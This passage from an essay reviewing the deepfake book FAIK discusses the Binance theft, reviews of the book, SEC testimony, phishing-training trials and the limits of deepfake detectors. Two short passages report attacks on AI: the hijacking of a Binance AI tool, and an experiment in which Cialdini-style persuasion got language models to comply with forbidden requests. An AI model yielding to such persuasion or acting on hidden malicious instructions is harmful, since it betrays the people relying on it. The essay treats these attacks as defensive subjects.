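The other difficulty is that attackers now target AI tools as well as people. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

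Seven months before *FAIK* came out, Carpenter suggested in 8th Layer Insights' *How AI Can Deceive and be Deceived* (2024) that techniques for deceiving people might also work on AI. His guest, the researcher Matthew Canham, defined "cognitive security" as the protection of people, AI systems and combinations of the two. Canham described an experiment in which researchers got language models to comply with forbidden requests by using principles of human persuasion from Robert Cialdini's *Influence*. Carpenter's employer, KnowBe4, sells products for securing both employees and autonomous AI agents, and he discussed the need to secure both at its 2026 conference, according to Techstrong TV (2026).

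The Binance case is consistent with the view that people are the target, since a sham job interview is very traditional social engineering. But it also shows the limits of the habits. An employee can learn to hang up and call back, but that won't stop an AI tool from acting on a malicious instruction that no employee sees. The company has to decide beforehand what the tool can access and which actions need a person's approval.

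## How reviewers and security practitioners received the book

### The reviews

*FAIK* has received few published reviews, all favourable. Most appeared in the security and technology press, and none seems to have come from an academic journal or a library magazine. The US-based Social Science Research Council lists the book in an online database but gives only the publisher's description.

Rothke, a security manager at Tapad, reviewed the book for the RSA Conference website just before the 2024 US election. He had already reviewed Carpenter's 2019 book, and he called this one "informative" and "interesting and entertaining". He singled out SIFT as one of the more compelling defences. He also noted that Carpenter spends seven chapters on problems before discussing defences in the eighth. Rothke doesn't call this a fault, but going by the table of contents, two thirds of the main text comes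 before chapter 8, which is a lot to spend on problems in a practical guide.

John Mulhall, a cloud engineer and novelist who writes for Irish Tech News, thought *FAIK* "more holistic, wider in scope, yet more people focused" than related books, though he doesn't name any. The BetaNews reviewer liked it for similar reasons, calling it "no dry technical guide" and concluding that the problem is mainly one of human nature.

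The warmest review is by Bob Morris, on his own website. He lists the sections he valued most, with page numbers, including all of the last chapter, and calls the material there "brilliant". The rest of his review is mostly quotation, so it gives little reasoning for his praise.

Rowe, in Professional Security Magazine, called the book an excellent and trustworthy guide. His one reservation was that Carpenter tells readers to verify claims and share solid information, but somebody has to pay for that information. One of the ten fact-checking sites in the book belongs to the BBC, which Rowe helps fund through his television licence but Carpenter, as an American, does not. If the free sites lose their funding, finding trusted coverage becomes harder for everyone.

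The harsher opinions come from readers on Goodreads, where 35 of 56 ratings are four or five stars. One reader compared the book to "an extremely long AI generated LinkedIn post", and another thought it should have been half as long. A third gave up on recommending it because she found it repetitive and badly organised, which she blamed partly on Carpenter's use of AI. She may be overstating how much of the prose AI wrote, but his introduction doesn't specify the amount. All three thought the information was good. Other readers loved the jokes and footnotes.

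None of these reviewers tested whether the advice works. Rothke also recommends a commercial product for detecting AI-generated content, so his position is closer to the software industry's than Carpenter's is.

### Endorsements and the SEC

The jacket endorsements are promotional. The security author Ted Harrington praises Carpenter without mentioning the book. The ethical hacker known as FC calls it a "must-read". Lisa Plaggemier, executive director of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit that promotes online safety, says the book "helps empower people to protect themselves". By March 2025 Carpenter sat on the alliance's board, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on March 6, 2025* (2025). The alliance also billed him as the author of *FAIK* for its webinar *Convene Chats*.

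Those minutes are from the meeting where Carpenter testified to the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee on a panel about fraud against ordinary investors. They list his job, his podcast and his board seat, but not the book. In his prepared statement, he introduced himself as the book's author, cited it as his source for the exploitation zone, and reused the line about means, motive and opportunity from its last chapter. Carpenter (2025) writes in *Seeing (and Hearing) Isn't Believing* that he also demonstrated his DEF CON voice bot, fake celebrity endorsements and software that changed his face during a live video.

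He asked the regulator for three things:

- a task force on AI financial fraud, inside the SEC unit that already deals with cyber threats and new technology;
- clearer rules on what companies must disclose about their AI products, along with encouragement for watermarks, digital signatures or similar ways to authenticate earnings calls and financial statements;
- a requirement that financial institutions use fraud detection designed for AI, including deepfake detectors and monitoring for unusual high-value transactions.

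He advised businesses to train their employees, buy detection tools and prepare a response plan for deepfake fraud, so that a worried employee knows whom to tell. He also wanted more than one form of verification for risky transactions and messages from executives.

The committee discussed the panel's evidence but, according to the minutes, did not vote on any of these proposals. Its only vote on a recommendation that day concerned investors' right to sue under an unrelated part of securities law. In July 2026 Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer who had advised the Secretary of Homeland Security, told a Senate committee that the country still had no national law on deepfake fraud, although some states had passed their own and federal regulators were using general fraud rules (Ferraro, 2026, *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*). His first recommendation was public education, which he wanted to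 reach older people through those they already trust, such as pharmacists, doctors and clergy.

### Does training employees work?

Companies have trained staff against phishing for years, and Carpenter wants them to do the same for deepfakes. The best evidence on phishing training is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian healthcare provider, over eight months of 2023. Each month the provider sent them a harmless phishing email. In four of the five groups, employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, while those in the fifth, the control group, saw only an error message.

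Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than the effect of the email itself. A message about a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

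More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email than those who started one and left. The interactive lesson may have taught them something. More careful people may also be more likely to finish, but that would not easily explain why employees who finished a static page did no better than those who left it.

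KnowBe4 supplied the provider's annual course, while a competitor, Proofpoint, supplied the material for the randomised part. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had just taken the annual course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and a benefit that lasted all year would produce the same pattern. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that people lose what they learn from these courses within months.

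When the trade publication SC Media asked KnowBe4 to respond, Grimes dismissed such research in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* as "limited, sub-optimal studies" that don't run training the way his company recommends. He said the share of employees who click falls from more than 30 percent among new customers to under 5 percent. Hoxhunt, another training company, makes a similar defence in its podcast episode *Does Security Awareness Training Even Work?*, asking whether the real problem is annual courses that companies run for compliance.

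Grimes, who admits he has "a bias", recommends training and test emails at least once a month. UC San Diego Health did send monthly tests, though its full course was annual, so his objection about frequency applies to only part of the programme. A bigger problem is that his own figures compare customers before and after training without a control group. When one email fools 2 percent of people and another fools 31 percent, a company can improve its score just by sending emails that are easier to spot. Grimes also reports that about 90 percent of an audience at the Black Hat conference raised their hands when a speaker asked whether training works, which is evidence of what security professionals believe.

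His claim that some attacks will always get past the filters is better supported. UC San Diego Health's own security chief, Scott Currie, still combines technology with training. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the organisation receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. Even a filter that worked 99.9 percent of the time could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious messages.

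*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a second large experiment, on 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, which found that training had no significant effect on clicking or on reporting suspicious emails. But only 462 of them were in the untrained group, so the experiment is better evidence against a large benefit than against one as small as the one found in San Diego, which it could easily have missed.

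These results weaken Carpenter's advice to companies more than his advice to readers. Someone who chooses to read a book about deception is paying more attention than an employee who closes a web page after ten seconds, and the older adults who did well after a media literacy course had also volunteered. But nobody seems to have tested whether reading *FAIK* changes what people do. And the workplace trials measured clicks on emails, which may not predict how someone handles a phone call that imitates their boss's voice.

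### Detectors and call-backs

In March 2025 Carpenter wanted the SEC to make financial institutions use deepfake detection. In May 2026 he told Fowler that detection would probably never be fully reliable and that he was "not going to rely on it". He said that as soon as he knew how a detector worked, he would find a way around it.

This is less of a reversal than it sounds. He had already told the SEC that the tools were imperfect and that businesses needed a "layered strategy", in which one defence can catch what another misses. A detector he would never trust alone can still be worth having as one of several. But requiring every institution to buy one is a stronger proposal, and he gave the committee no error rates to support it.

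Error rates matter because most calls are genuine. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 video calls, of which ten are fake, with a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of real calls. The detector will catch nine fakes and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The numbers are invented, but any detector that looks for something rare has this problem. The bank can't refuse every flagged call, so it needs another way to check them. It also needs to protect itself against the tenth fake, which the detector missed.

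Layered defenses help most when the layers fail for different reasons. If a detector misses half of all fakes and a separate check misses one in ten, only 5 percent get past both, as long as the failures are unrelated. But if employees skip the second check whenever the detector clears a call, half of all fakes get through. A company that buys a detector therefore has to keep using its other checks on calls the detector clears.

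Even a perfect detector would show only whether a call is synthetic, not whether the caller is honest, because an honest executive might use AI to repair bad audio and a criminal can lie in his own voice.

A call-back to a number the company already has on file avoids the question. A second approval requires another person to agree before money moves. Both could have helped in the Arup fraud, in which, according to Ferraro, the employee sent the money in fifteen transactions, supposedly for a secret project. A rule requiring a call-back and a colleague's approval for every large transfer would have given the company fifteen chances to stop. The employee would also have had to explain the payments to someone outside the fake meeting, making the secrecy harder to maintain.

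Some technical defences also work without anyone having to spot a fake. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more for their money from physical security keys, which a user needs in addition to a password, and from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. According to Rowe, Carpenter also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. These tools protect accounts, but they would not have stopped the Arup employee, who had permission to send money and believed he should.

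Reporting can protect colleagues even when training doesn't change who clicks. Rozema and Davis counted each test email separately for each group of employees and found that in 36 to 55 percent of cases, somebody reported the message before anyone clicked. A security team that acts on the first report can remove the remaining copies.

Procedures only work if employees follow them. A scammer posing as the chief executive will say there is no time for a call-back, and an employee who expects trouble for delaying the real chief executive may give in. Managers can reduce that pressure by saying beforehand that nobody will be punished for checking, and by accepting the delay when they are the ones calling. Training might also be more useful if employees practised that awkward call instead of studying pictures of suspicious emails.
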